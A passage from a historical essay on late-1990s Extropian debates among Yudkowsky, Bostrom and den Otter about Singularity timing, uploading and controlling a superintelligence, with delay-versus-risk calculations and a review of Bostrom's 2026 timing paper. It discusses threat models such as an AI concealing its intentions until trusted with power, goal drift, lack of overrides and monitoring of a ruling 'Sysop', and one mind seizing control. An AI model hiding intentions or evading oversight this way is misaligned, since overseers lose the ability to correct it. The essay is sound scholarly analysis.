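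He also thought that delay was dangerous in itself, because the longer the Singularity took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first. He built a programme on this idea in 2000. He did not care morally when the Singularity came, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so. The universe had already gone fifteen billion years without one, and he would trade any amount of time for a better chance of reaching a Singularity. By that reasoning he should have welcomed a delay that made it more likely, and he agreed that his answer to Bostrom's hypothetical would depend on whether the delay did so. But he didn't believe that such delays existed. He also asked whether Bostrom perhaps meant that they should hurry, given that 150,000 people die every day.

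Bostrom answered that the deaths counted, but that one had to weigh them against everyone who had ever died or might yet live. He accepted "sooner is better" as a possible rule of thumb with exceptions. A delay of a year or two might give the builders time to adjust the machine's goals. He thought they would need that time because, as he had told Yudkowsky, knowing what is good doesn't make a mind pursue it. He proposed building in strong moral drives and tying them to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

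On 6 December, after Bostrom had explained that you can know something without being completely certain of it, Yudkowsky wrote that they were "basically in agreement" about RA1. About forty minutes later he called the moral drives "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that a machine that can recognize good and bad and also has orders to protect humans may find that the two conflict. It might then remove the source of the conflict, and he would want to be as far away as the Magellanic Clouds when that happened.

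He then asked Bostrom to define "human". If the programmers wrote the definition too rigidly, the machine would protect whatever fit it, and the people who did would live for trillions of years. They couldn't upload, because an upload would no longer count as human, and they couldn't even change themselves enough to stop being bored. He pictured them screaming without end and said he would prefer a quick death. In this objection, unlike the one about conflicting orders, the machine does precisely what its makers told it. The result is still worse than extinction, so a rule that protects humans could be more dangerous than no rule.

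Yudkowsky put the chance that coercing an AI would bring paradise rather than extermination at 1%. But people would also have to ban human intelligence enhancement or put the same constraints on enhanced humans, and he thought lasting constraints on human minds would cut the chance by another factor of a hundred, to one in ten thousand. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, though people might get run over trying to slow it down. He said delay always did harm, though how much might vary with the circumstances.

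Bostrom (1998) answered the next evening. He proposed defining a moral system that greatly values our survival and our gradual change into posthumans, and giving the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. The definition didn't have to be perfect, he argued, because a superintelligence could work out what its makers meant. The builders could also add a clause that let humans, or their descendants, overrule the other laws by democratic decision. When asked "What if we get it wrong?" he replied, "Then possibly we're fucked." He also suggested that people latch on to the truck early, before it picked up speed, and climb into the driver's seat.

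The reply about definitions is good but incomplete. A machine that understands what people meant by "human" will know that they didn't mean the screaming. But by Bostrom's distinction, understanding what they meant won't make it care, so the outcome depends on giving it the right desire, and he didn't say how to do that. He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling superintelligences.

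By this stage Yudkowsky was claiming that it would be *immoral* to make sure the machines were kind to humans. He thought it as bad as torturing children to death, "but with a much higher certainty of evil". This is hard to reconcile with RA1. He may have meant that it is wrong to force a mind to put anything else ahead of what is right, whatever turns out to be right. But then the harm arises only if protecting humans conflicts with what is right, and according to RA1 nobody knows whether it does.

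Bostrom said he would protect humans even if it were slightly immoral, simply because we want to survive, and that Yudkowsky was asking people to engineer their own martyrdom. He then gave an argument that Yudkowsky could have accepted without giving up RA1. The universe has ample resources, and letting a few unenhanced humans live would use very little of them. If human life later proves to have great moral value, sparing it will have prevented a catastrophe, and if it proves to have none, little will have been wasted. Bostrom called this a "moral insurance policy". It should appeal more to someone who has no idea what matters than to someone who is sure, because nobody can reverse an extermination.

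Yudkowsky did not want people to die. Around the same time, he told Paul Hughes that he would hardly be disillusioned if humans could "slowly and unhurriedly" grow into superintelligent beings. By 2004, he was writing that he had been mistaken to believe superintelligent beings would inevitably be benevolent.

### What a year's delay costs

Neither of them calculated how much safer a delay would have to make the Singularity to justify 150,000 deaths a day. About 55 million people would die during a year's delay. With about six billion people alive at the time, each percentage point added to everyone's chance of surviving the Singularity would save 60 million expected lives. A year's delay would therefore save as many expected lives as it loses if it raised that chance by roughly 0.9 percentage points. Raising the chance from 50% to 52% would save 120 million expected lives, compared with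 the 55 million lost during the delay.

This overstates the harm of delay because it assumes an immediate launch would have saved everyone who dies during the year, when some of them would have died in a failed launch. Let *p* be the chance that an immediate launch goes well, *N* the population, *D* the number who die in the year and Δ the increase in *p* from waiting. Launching now leaves *pN* expected survivors, and waiting leaves (*p* + Δ)(*N* − *D*). Waiting is better when Δ is greater than *pD*/(*N* − *D*).

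| Chance that an immediate launch goes well | Improvement needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.83 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.46 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.09 percentage points |

The worse the odds of a good outcome, the less there is to lose by waiting. In Bostrom's hypothetical, a one-year delay improves those odds dramatically, so the delay is clearly worth it.

Yudkowsky objected to the hypothetical itself, and the most important thing missing from the calculation is the risk he feared, that humanity would destroy itself during the delay. Suppose there is a 1% chance of that happening in the extra year. If an immediate launch has a 50% chance of going well, the improvement needed to justify waiting then rises from 0.46 to 0.97 percentage points. If the chance of self-destruction is 5%, it rises to about 3.1 points. Nobody in 1998 had a reliable figure for that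 risk, or for how much safer a year of work would make the machine. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a rival launches in the meantime.

It also counts every failure as death, although Yudkowsky's example was of something worse. It doesn't account for how long or how well people live afterwards. And it leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. Bostrom showed five years later that including them makes an enormous difference to the answer.

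Economists and philosophers have since built fuller versions. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the background risk that builds up each year against the one-off risk of launching AGI. In the model, people should keep waiting as long as each year's safety work cuts the launch risk by a larger percentage than that year's background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who want to save their own lives should accept even higher risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, an actor who would not launch at a 30% risk might launch once a new technique cut the risk to 10%.

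### Changing the order instead of the date

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. He roughly ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways the world might end suddenly, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, which involves no malice, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

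His definition also rules out stopping technology for good, which would be an existential disaster because humanity would never reach its potential. Bostrom doubted that bans would hold anyway. With many independent powers and limited surveillance, somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential. For something like a self-replicating robot that can survive in the wild, one breach of a ban could be fatal.

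He argued that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He called his policy *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Under this policy, defences against nanotechnology should be in place before many independent powers can attack with it. In biotechnology, people should push ahead with vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and hold back biological weapons for as long as possible. Work that helps attack and defence equally is neutral, unless it is done in countries there is reason to trust.

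Bostrom ranked superintelligence among both the gravest dangers and the best protections, and in 2002 he favoured developing it early. He argued that it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanorobots and a working defence, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that if it matters that the first superintelligence is an uploaded human and not an AI, it may be better to develop nanotechnology first, since it would make uploading much easier.

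This position was much closer to Yudkowsky's than Bostrom's had been in 1998. He wrote that the dangers of superintelligence are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". That is a reason to hurry only if waiting wouldn't reduce the dangers much, and his hypothetical year of delay was meant to show that it might. Differential development is compatible with both points, because people can speed up safety research as well as superintelligence. But then the gap between their progress matters, rather than how "early" superintelligence arrives.

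Later work hasn't settled which way the comparison goes. *Differential technological development*, an essay that applied Bostrom's idea to survey estimates of various risks, found that faster AI progress could easily reduce humanity's total risk of extinction-scale catastrophes. But changing the values of a few parameters, all very hard to estimate, could reverse the result.

### Two answers in one paper

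Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the losses from delay on a far larger scale. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, the resources of each star might power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. The stars could therefore run 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay in colonizing the supercluster loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who don't believe in simulated people, the same calculation with ten billion ordinary humans around each star gives a loss of more than ten trillion possible lives per second.

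Bostrom argued that a total utilitarian, who adds up all the well-being there will ever be, should put safety ahead of speed, even though that view seems to make speed matter most. Galaxies last for billions of years, so if people can use the supercluster for a billion years or more, one per cent of its value amounts to at least ten million years of use. Cutting the risk of existential disaster by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be the total utilitarian's priorities one to four.

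Yudkowsky reasoned in much the same way in his remark about fifteen billion years, giving time almost no weight compared with probability. But in 1998 he cared about the probability that superintelligence would exist at all, while Bostrom's figure concerns the probability that a civilization with worthwhile lives spreads through space.

(Later writers often use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss if humanity never expands into space, or does so badly. The wiki entry *Astronomical waste* points out that this isn't what the title refers to, which is the cost of expanding late.)

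Bostrom then considered a *person-affecting* view, on which human extinction is bad because it harms actual people, not because it prevents possible happy people from existing. If nobody alive today will live to see galaxies colonized, extinction would cut perhaps forty years from each of six billion lives. That would be a huge disaster, but one comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it wouldn't automatically take priority.

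But he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that some living people will last that long below 1%, because a Singularity or a breakthrough against ageing might come in time. They could then live for perhaps billions of subjective years, so even a small chance of surviving until the technology exists is worth a great deal to them. The person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh death from old age against death in a catastrophe, and has a reason for speed that the total utilitarian lacks.

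The calculation from the 1998 figures belongs to this second view because it counts only how many people already alive would survive. It puts the loss from a year's delay at about 0.9 percentage points. On the total view, if one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay, the loss from a year's delay is a ten-millionth of a point, about nine million times less. Someone who accepts the total view should therefore take nearly any delay that makes the outcome safer, and the daily death toll hardly affects that conclusion. Decent estimates are needed to judge whether a delay is worth it for someone who cares only about people now alive.

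### The 2026 paper

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) supplied the detailed person-affecting calculation. By then Yudkowsky had changed sides and, with Nate Soares, had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replied that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, and he put the number of deaths each day at 170,000. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette.

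The simplest version of Bostrom's calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. The limit is this high because success is assumed to add so many years. If it added only 20, for a total of 60, the limit would be about 33%.

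But people can also wait. In the next model everyone faces a constant yearly death rate *m*₀ of 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance that a launch ends in catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *r* as safety work goes on. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Some values worked out from the formula show how it behaves:

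| Yearly cut in the launch risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays are worthwhile when the starting risk is high and safety work progresses fairly slowly. They are unnecessary if the work goes very fast, and they gain little if it hardly progresses, while people die in the meantime.

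The paper's assumption of a constant death rate of one in forty a year deserves more scrutiny than the paper gives it. At that rate, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die every year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to only 62 million a year. Most people are not close to death, so a short delay would mean far fewer deaths than the model implies. With the real rate, slightly under 0.8%, the best wait for a 20% starting risk and a 10% yearly cut in that risk rises from eight months to roughly a decade. The real rate will rise as today's population ages, so the assumption affects very long delays less. But for delays of a few years, which Bostrom mostly ends up discussing, it biases the result towards haste.

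Bostrom argues that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, since they value the extra centuries of life less. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, the best launch date is earlier, and caring less about the distant future can then also favour launching sooner. People who wouldn't risk their lives on a coin toss for the chance to live twice as long should be more cautious. A separate breakthrough against ageing could affect the timing most. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, Bostrom says, it might make sense to wait fifty years for the launch, because most people now alive could expect to see it.

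Most of his practical advice comes from asking when to delay. Before a full system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its own abilities to help with the safety work. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress on safety for some weeks or months, then a fast year or so, and then a slowdown. A pause at that stage adds more safety per month than one earlier or later. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to hurry until the system exists and then hold back for a few months or years.

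In another version, the developers don't know how risky their system is and learn about it from tests, so instead of a fixed launch date they need a policy of launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose and less time to wait, and should generally want an earlier launch than someone young and comfortable. Bostrom argues that the best date also moves earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off.

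Bostrom is much warier of real pauses than of ideal ones. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Work might move to secret programmes, to the military or to less careful countries. Computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. A short moratorium might also become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to work on safety, since that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But this requires a lead, and when he wrote, he thought the lead was no more than a few months.

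Bostrom's 2026 model still supports his 1998 answer that a one-year delay is worth it if it would dramatically improve everyone's chances. In the model, when a year's work halves a 50% risk, the best wait is nearly four years. But Bostrom has changed his view of how much danger to accept once the benefits of waiting no longer justify it, and of which mistake people are likely to make. His 1998 answer was to someone who thought delay always did harm, and by 2026 that same person was calling for a ban, which Bostrom was responding to.

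*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* develops the person-affecting half of the argument in *Astronomical Waste* and leaves aside the half about future generations, so it doesn't overturn the earlier paper. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says that he had also meant to analyse timing from the standpoint of minimizing existential risk, and that this "might never get done". He warns that the best date all things considered depends on factors he left out. By his 2003 figures, including future generations would far outweigh everything in the 2026 tables.

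Readers could easily miss the restriction. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter on AI research, headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, called the disclaimer a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless advice as only the output of a calculation. Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his view of AI, thinks researchers are responsible for which half of a problem they publish first. The complaint is fair for a paper on policy, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong.

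Häggström also objects that most people care about more than their own well-being, and many care about future generations, so the model may misdescribe even the existing people it is meant to serve. He suggests that if ordinary people were asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, they would not say 95%, or even 1%. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent. The omission is clear in the surgery comparison, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and building superintelligence would put everyone in the patient's position.

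## Den Otter: self-interest and uploading before AI

Like Bostrom, den Otter was willing to delay the Singularity, but for his own sake rather than for the sake of everyone alive. In September 1999 he summed up his philosophy. The goal is "infinite existence under the best possible conditions", the means are reason, science and technology, and the motive is enlightened self-interest. He called this outlook "Internalist", as opposed to Yudkowsky's Externalism.

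### What an Internalist wants

Den Otter saw survival as a requirement for his ultimate goal, pleasure. In August 1999 he argued that people pursue goals because success gives them pleasure, so pleasure is their real aim. Since the dead can't feel pleasure, he reasoned, any sensible plan has to include staying alive. He admitted that all ultimate goals are arbitrary, and claimed only that "intelligent hedonism" was a safe choice until something better turned up. He had also written that March that even if there is an objective morality, staying alive gives people time to think about it.

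That is a clever reply to the Interim logic, since it also starts from not knowing what matters. But it shows only that somebody should survive to look for the answer, and Yudkowsky didn't mind if that somebody was a machine.

Yudkowsky also objected that survival helps with most goals but not all. Someone who wants to maximize human pleasure might rationally die fighting for it. He said the feeling of success is a sign that a goal has been reached, not the goal itself. This seems right. Parents who buy life insurance want their children to be provided for, even though they won't be alive to see it. Den Otter could reply that the parents are buying themselves peace of mind, but the insurance gives them that only because they already care about their children.

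The two also disagreed about what counts as surviving. Yudkowsky asked whether, if two minds ended up in exactly the same state, it would matter that one had started as den Otter and the other as Bill Gates. It mattered a great deal to den Otter, who wanted his consciousness to continue unbroken and to feel "the glory of ascension" in person. He therefore regarded any Power (a superintelligent being) other than himself as an unacceptable threat, even one that had once been human. When Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, suggested screening the first uploads with lie detectors and an oath of office, den Otter answered that the dangerous candidates would cheat or bribe their way through, and that even the kindest person might become a genocidal Power.

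Max More asked why superintelligences should see uploads as rivals and not as more people to trade with. Den Otter replied that a mind that can enlarge itself at will needs no partners, so its peers bring it no benefit. Since they also use resources and may turn hostile, he argued, their value is negative, and a rational mind will keep their number down. More disagreed, but he too preferred enhancing humans to building independent AI, and he thought it sensible to face such minds from a position of strength.

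The argument causes trouble for den Otter's own plan, which was to create several superintelligences at once.

### Uploading together and leaving Earth

In July 1999 den Otter proposed concentrating on uploading and, once the technology worked, uploading everyone in the project at the same time. By "uploading" den Otter meant all the neural interfaces and enhancements that could gradually make a brain less organic. Den Otter thought that scanning a brain and loading the result into a computer was useless to the person scanned, because the mind that wakes up is a copy. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also distinguishes this kind of scanning from replacing the brain part by part.

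He wanted to test the procedure on rodents, dogs and monkeys, and then on people. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he says these should preferably be "people who don't grasp the full potential of being uploaded, for obvious reasons". Presumably this is because a test subject who did grasp it could become the first Power while the organizers were still waiting their turn. He expected keen computer gamers to volunteer. This part of the plan depends on people who don't know what they are agreeing to, and an egoist thinking of joining should also wonder what else the organizers are withholding.

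Once uploaded, members would test upgrades on slowed-down copies of themselves, then delete the copies or merge with them. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind. Den Otter suggested removing their free will, and said a slow copy couldn't do much about it anyway. Non-conscious computers would keep everyone upgrading at the same pace for a while, but "sooner or later it's every upload for himself". In his main statement of March 2000, den Otter suggested launching each person into space in a self-sufficient capsule. Alternatively, they could share one computer and fight or merge there.

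He also wanted to leave Earth before any of this, to escape a war fought with nanotechnology. He suggested a larger version of Robert Zubrin's Mars Direct plan, with a ship or base that could keep people alive for at least ten years while the research went on. If war came early, a bunker in the middle of Australia might do until the spaceship was ready. He thought people could hide from nanotechnology or even fight it, but no distance would protect them from a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky agreed that even the Andromeda galaxy wouldn't be far enough.

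The timetable was the weakest part of den Otter's plan. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology in 2015, AI beyond human level in 2020, the first uploads in 2040 and uploading for ordinary people in 2060. He concluded that den Otter would have to prevent war for 45 years and AI for 40. Den Otter reduced these to 25 and 20 years, since he needed only the first wave of uploads and intended to be part of it. He called this very hard but feasible.

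He then found a problem with Yudkowsky's dates. Yudkowsky expected nearly every nanotechnology then on paper to exist within a year of the first working assembler, a machine that builds things molecule by molecule, yet he allowed another 25 years for uploading. The 2040 estimate for uploading came from an article by Ralph Merkle that, as den Otter pointed out, left out nanotechnology. Den Otter thought that with nanotechnology, uploading might be possible by 2020. Yudkowsky later answered that connecting machines to a living brain takes far more advanced nanotechnology than destroying the world does. That may be true, but it doesn't establish how many more years uploading would take.

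### Did he want to outlaw AI?

Yudkowsky said in March 2000 that den Otter wanted to outlaw AI. Den Otter denied it the same day, writing "Ah no, outlawing never stopped anything". He thought he had used the word "curbed", and said he had not proposed that the state do the curbing.

Dan Fabulich asked what he did mean. Den Otter replied that concerned individuals or organizations could warn the leading AI scientists and their funders that their work might wipe out humanity. He thought most of them were naive rather than evil and would listen. The two sides might then agree on mass uploading with the help of some weak form of AI. If persuasion failed, "one would have to resort to more, um, *coercive* means", which he left to the reader's imagination.

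Den Otter did not propose a law, but the year before he had hinted at something that could be worse, remarking with a winking face that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI wouldn't be very hard. Yudkowsky answered that one bullet would do it, but would only delay AI by a few years. He compared this to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. Den Otter replied that it at least slows the car down.

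Fabulich explained why a legal ban would be difficult. Yudkowsky's plan began with a better programming language and a good debugger, so a ban would have to cover debuggers and self-optimizing compilers. Nobody could say which of these was the first step to a mind. This objection to banning the early steps has less force against den Otter's idea of talking to the few people most likely to succeed.

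### Is an upload safer than an AI?

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, reopened the argument on 12 March with an offer. He proposed building a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would manage the solar system much as an operating system manages a computer. It would let den Otter upload and improve himself as he liked, but stop him from harming anyone else. Yudkowsky thought this could happen before 2015, whereas uploading a thousand people together could not. (In the event, 2015 passed without either.)

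They agreed on more than the title suggests. Both thought that nobody could force a sufficiently advanced mind to do anything, even by writing its code. Both were also willing to assume a 50% chance that an AI's motives would let humans survive, though Den Otter privately thought the odds were worse. He also pointed out that people might survive without having a good life, because the machine might keep them in some "backwater simulation".

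Den Otter preferred uploads because an upload can bargain with other uploads or outwit them, while an unenhanced person can do neither with a superintelligence. Since flawed humans would program the AI, he saw no reason to trust it more than its programmers, "let alone myself".

Yudkowsky thought that people who trust themselves in this way underestimate what upgrading would do to them. Human minds didn't evolve to survive changes to their own structure, and he expected insanity to be a much greater danger for an upload than for an AI built to be changed. His example was anosognosia, in which brain damage paralyses a patient's arm or leg and leaves the patient unable to notice. Such patients explain the paralysis away and get angry when anyone corrects them. An upload with comparable damage might feel well. Den Otter said he had already changed beyond recognition since he was two, and he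 didn't mind doing so again if he stayed conscious and reasonably in control, but patients with anosognosia feel in control when they aren't.

Yudkowsky also argued that an AI has no natural bias towards itself, because selfishness is a product of evolution. Den Otter replied that a mind with any goal must stay alive to pursue it, that staying alive requires control over its surroundings, and that other minds reduce that control. Writers on AI safety later called this kind of reasoning instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky answered that the Sysop wouldn't kill people to protect its goal, because its goal is to protect them. He conceded that a machine whose goal was to make shoes might. Den Otter accepted this as long as the Sysop kept its original goals, but feared that a fault or some unknown process would change them.

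### One winner in a thousand

Yudkowsky gave a Sysop at least a 30% chance of working, and each member of a thousand-person upload group at most a 0.1% chance of surviving without one. He said that only the comparison between these two probabilities mattered.

The smaller number rests on his claim that nobody can synchronize uploads. A mind that has improved itself is better at making the next improvement, so whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. The leader knows that anyone else who got there first could rule the rest, and so takes control before they can. Only one person wins, so if all thousand start as equals, each has a one in a thousand chance.

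Whether a small lead becomes decisive depends on how ability grows. If everyone's ability doubles once a month, a member who starts a day early stays about 2% ahead, and the computers that keep the group in step might cope with that. But if the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings fit into two months, and the early starter reaches whatever limit physics sets a day before anyone else. Yudkowsky's argument requires something like this second kind of growth, which he expected but could not demonstrate.

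It also needs the winner to get rid of the others. Den Otter thought that equally strong uploads would more likely hold back for fear of retaliation, as the nuclear powers had. Let *c* be the chance that such a peace holds, and suppose that otherwise only one of *n* members survives. Each member's chance of surviving is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*.

With a thousand members, this is 0.1% only if *c* is zero. If *c* is 40%, each member's chance is also about 40%, which beats Yudkowsky's 30%. (Den Otter had told More that rational minds reduce the number of their peers. The two claims are compatible if attacking an equal costs too much, but then everything depends on the uploads staying equal.)

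Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He put the chance that an established balance between equal Powers would last at 20–40%, but he didn't believe a group could get from a basement laboratory to that balance without somebody gaining the power to strike first. Even if *c* is 40%, the group needs more than a 75% chance of reaching the balance to beat a 30% chance with the Sysop. If *c* is 70%, it needs more than about 43%.

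When den Otter asked where the 30% came from, Yudkowsky said he had pulled it "out of thin air". He then defended a range of 10–70%, arguing that anyone who went below 10% would be claiming knowledge that nobody has. But not knowing a plan's chance of success doesn't mean the chance is at least 10%. If it did, the uploading plan would deserve at least 10% too, and den Otter did go on to claim the same 10–70% for uploads.

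Den Otter thought that even a 0.1% share of control was better than none. Yudkowsky asked him whether he would rather have one six-billionth of the solar system's mass for certain, or a one-in-six-billion chance of getting all of it. Den Otter chose the certain share, but said that his rivals were a small rich and technical elite, not six billion people, and that the AI was also a gamble. By choosing the certain share, he conceded that sharing is worth a lot to an egoist if somebody can guarantee the shares.

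### Does a ruling AI stay safe?

Yudkowsky said that if the Sysop didn't turn against people in its first few hours, they would be "safe forever". Den Otter pointed out that a few hours might be millions of years of thought for such a mind, enough time for it to change beyond recognition. After that it would still have billions of years to go wrong. He called it "pretty much a mathematical certainty" that more time brings more opportunities for failure.

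The total risk of disaster can keep growing without approaching 100%. A constant 1% chance every hour would make disaster practically certain in the end, but if the chance started at 1% and halved every hour, the total would never exceed 2%. Yudkowsky expected something like the second case, because he thought a fast mind would soon finish any reasoning that could affect its basic goals and change only the "sixth decimal place" afterwards. Den Otter thought the search for ultimate answers might never end, in which case the risk might not fall at all.

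John Grigg, another subscriber, worried that an AI might hide its intentions until people had given it more power. Yudkowsky replied that a Sysop would have no reason to wait, because nobody could stop it even at the start. His reply doesn't address the period before the AI became all-powerful, when its makers would still be deciding whether to trust it.

"Who monitors the Sysop?" den Otter asked. Yudkowsky had considered letting the programmers override it, but decided that the public anxiety this would cause was worse than the danger of having no override. Den Otter compared the arrangement to a government putting chips in everyone's heads to prevent violence, which the Extropians would have hated. Yudkowsky thought the two differed because human rulers have evolved to be corruptible and an AI has not. Den Otter suggested building between three and ten Sysops that would act only on a majority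 vote, like the computers on the Space Shuttle. Yudkowsky preferred to put the backups inside one mind, and said that several minds of the same design would be likely to cause trouble. Voting catches random faults, but not a design error that all the Sysops share.

Den Otter also pointed out an inconsistency. Yudkowsky held that only a superintelligence can discover what is right, yet he also said that it should stop people from harming one another. Yudkowsky replied that such protections were only suggestions, for use if the machine found no objective morality. People would therefore have no guarantee of protection if it did find one.

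### Why not both?

Fabulich thought Yudkowsky and den Otter could stop arguing and both get into space and build the AI as fast as possible. The projects needed different specialists, and Yudkowsky could even work on his program from orbit by radio. Space would protect people from nanotechnology, though not from a hostile AI. Yudkowsky said he had already proposed doing both, and den Otter agreed that everyone should get into space and "sort our differences out later".

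This settled the question of space travel but not the order of AI and uploading, because whichever produced a Power first could shut out the other. Fabulich saw this too and concluded that "the race is on".

His idea works better for uploading than this suggests, as long as nobody holds AI back. A group that tries to upload and loses the race to an AI still has whatever chance the AI gives it, so its members lose little by trying. They face a real choice only when their plan requires slowing AI down, since the delay leaves more time for war. Yudkowsky made the same point in 1999, when he told den Otter to go ahead with uploading but not to ask him to wait. Den Otter had even welcomed Yudkowsky's offer to write a specialized AI that would run the uploads, calling it an "elegant compromize".

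### Without the egoism

Den Otter distinguished the practical dispute over which route gives a person better odds from the dispute over whether personal survival matters more than creating superintelligent successors. Yudkowsky argued that the second dispute made no difference, because egoists, altruists and Externalists should all choose the Sysop.

By the end, den Otter had said that Yudkowsky's approach made practical sense, "as a last desperate effort of a dying race", if nanotechnology was easy and soon became uncontrollable, and if strong AI was much easier than upgrading humans. In such an emergency he would accept a temporary Sysop. Yudkowsky thought these conditions held. Much of their quarrel was therefore about forecasts, which better evidence could in principle have settled.

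No forecast could settle whether den Otter's own survival should come first. He held that nothing matters to you after your death, not even the end of the universe. It doesn't follow that nothing you care about *now* can lie beyond your death, and readers who care about their children or strangers have no reason to adopt his goal. They can drop his insistence on being in the first wave, along with the idea of delaying everyone else's Singularity until he can join it. (Yudkowsky's principles for Singularitarians, written the same year, excluded a private Singularity.)

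Yudkowsky's 0.1%, the chance that one particular member of the group wins, is unimportant to these readers too. Someone who cares about humanity as a whole needs to know only whether the winner, whichever upload it is, would treat everyone else better than an AI would.

Den Otter argued in 1999 that if uploads keep their personalities, the altruists among them will protect ordinary humans, and the others probably won't risk a deadly fight over it. If uploads change beyond recognition, he wrote, humanity is no worse off than with an AI. He put everyone's chance of survival at better than 10%, and the participants' at up to 50%. Yudkowsky thought the second case more likely, and said that waiting for uploads would make a fatal war more probable. In March 2000, Yudkowsky spoke of a plan by Den Otter's group to upload and then erase the rest of humanity. Den Otter weakened his own case by replying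 that the erasing was "optional".

The outcome for outsiders also depends on how many uploads there are. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected fast, cheap copying to make Darwinian selection a powerful force again. Uploads would multiply and wages would fall, though total wealth should rise. Den Otter imagined a few new gods who might be generous, but even generous ones would have little control once the minds that copy themselves most came to outnumber the rest.

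Den Otter's warnings about AI don't depend on egoism. He argued that a nuclear war, and probably even a nanotechnological one, would leave survivors, while a malevolent superintelligence would kill everybody. That gives an altruist at least as much reason for caution as an egoist. He also told Yudkowsky that AI researchers were helping to create the odds they cited, because human enhancement would become more likely to come first if some of the top names switched to it. When Yudkowsky calculated that ten more years for six billion people would add only 1% to all the years humans had ever lived, den Otter answered that a decade matters "*to that person*", which an altruist can say about each of the six billion.

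## The programme of 2000: reach the Singularity before nanotechnological war

While Yudkowsky was arguing with den Otter about whose Singularity it should be, he was also organizing the people who wanted one. Between April 1999 and July 2000 he started a mailing list for them, wrote them a plan and a set of principles, and co-founded an institute. He argued for hurrying because humanity would soon be able to destroy itself with nanotechnology, and a superintelligence was the only thing likely to prevent this in time. This argument didn't depend on the Interim logic, by which people should build a superintelligence to find out what is right, so anyone who wanted humanity to survive could accept it, whatever they thought about objective morality.

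### A list for people with something to offer

In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) reported three complaints about the Extropians list: subscribers rarely discussed what to do now, the people talking lacked the means to act, and too many posts were poor. On 5 April 1999 he announced a separate list, to open six days later, for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He would approve every member himself. He wanted members with time, brains, influence or money, and since he found Singularitarians "rather oversupplied with brains relative to money", he would admit any millionaire who thought they might be interested.

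The charter barred philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future is desirable in principle. Members could briefly cite a moral principle against a specific proposal, but had to go back to the Extropians to argue further. A member was supposed to have 80% support in a vote before claiming that "Singularitarians think" something. These rules were sensible for a group that wanted to get work done, but they also meant that the people most eager to hurry the Singularity had agreed not to discuss on their own list whether the result would be worth having.

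### Why the Plan was in a hurry

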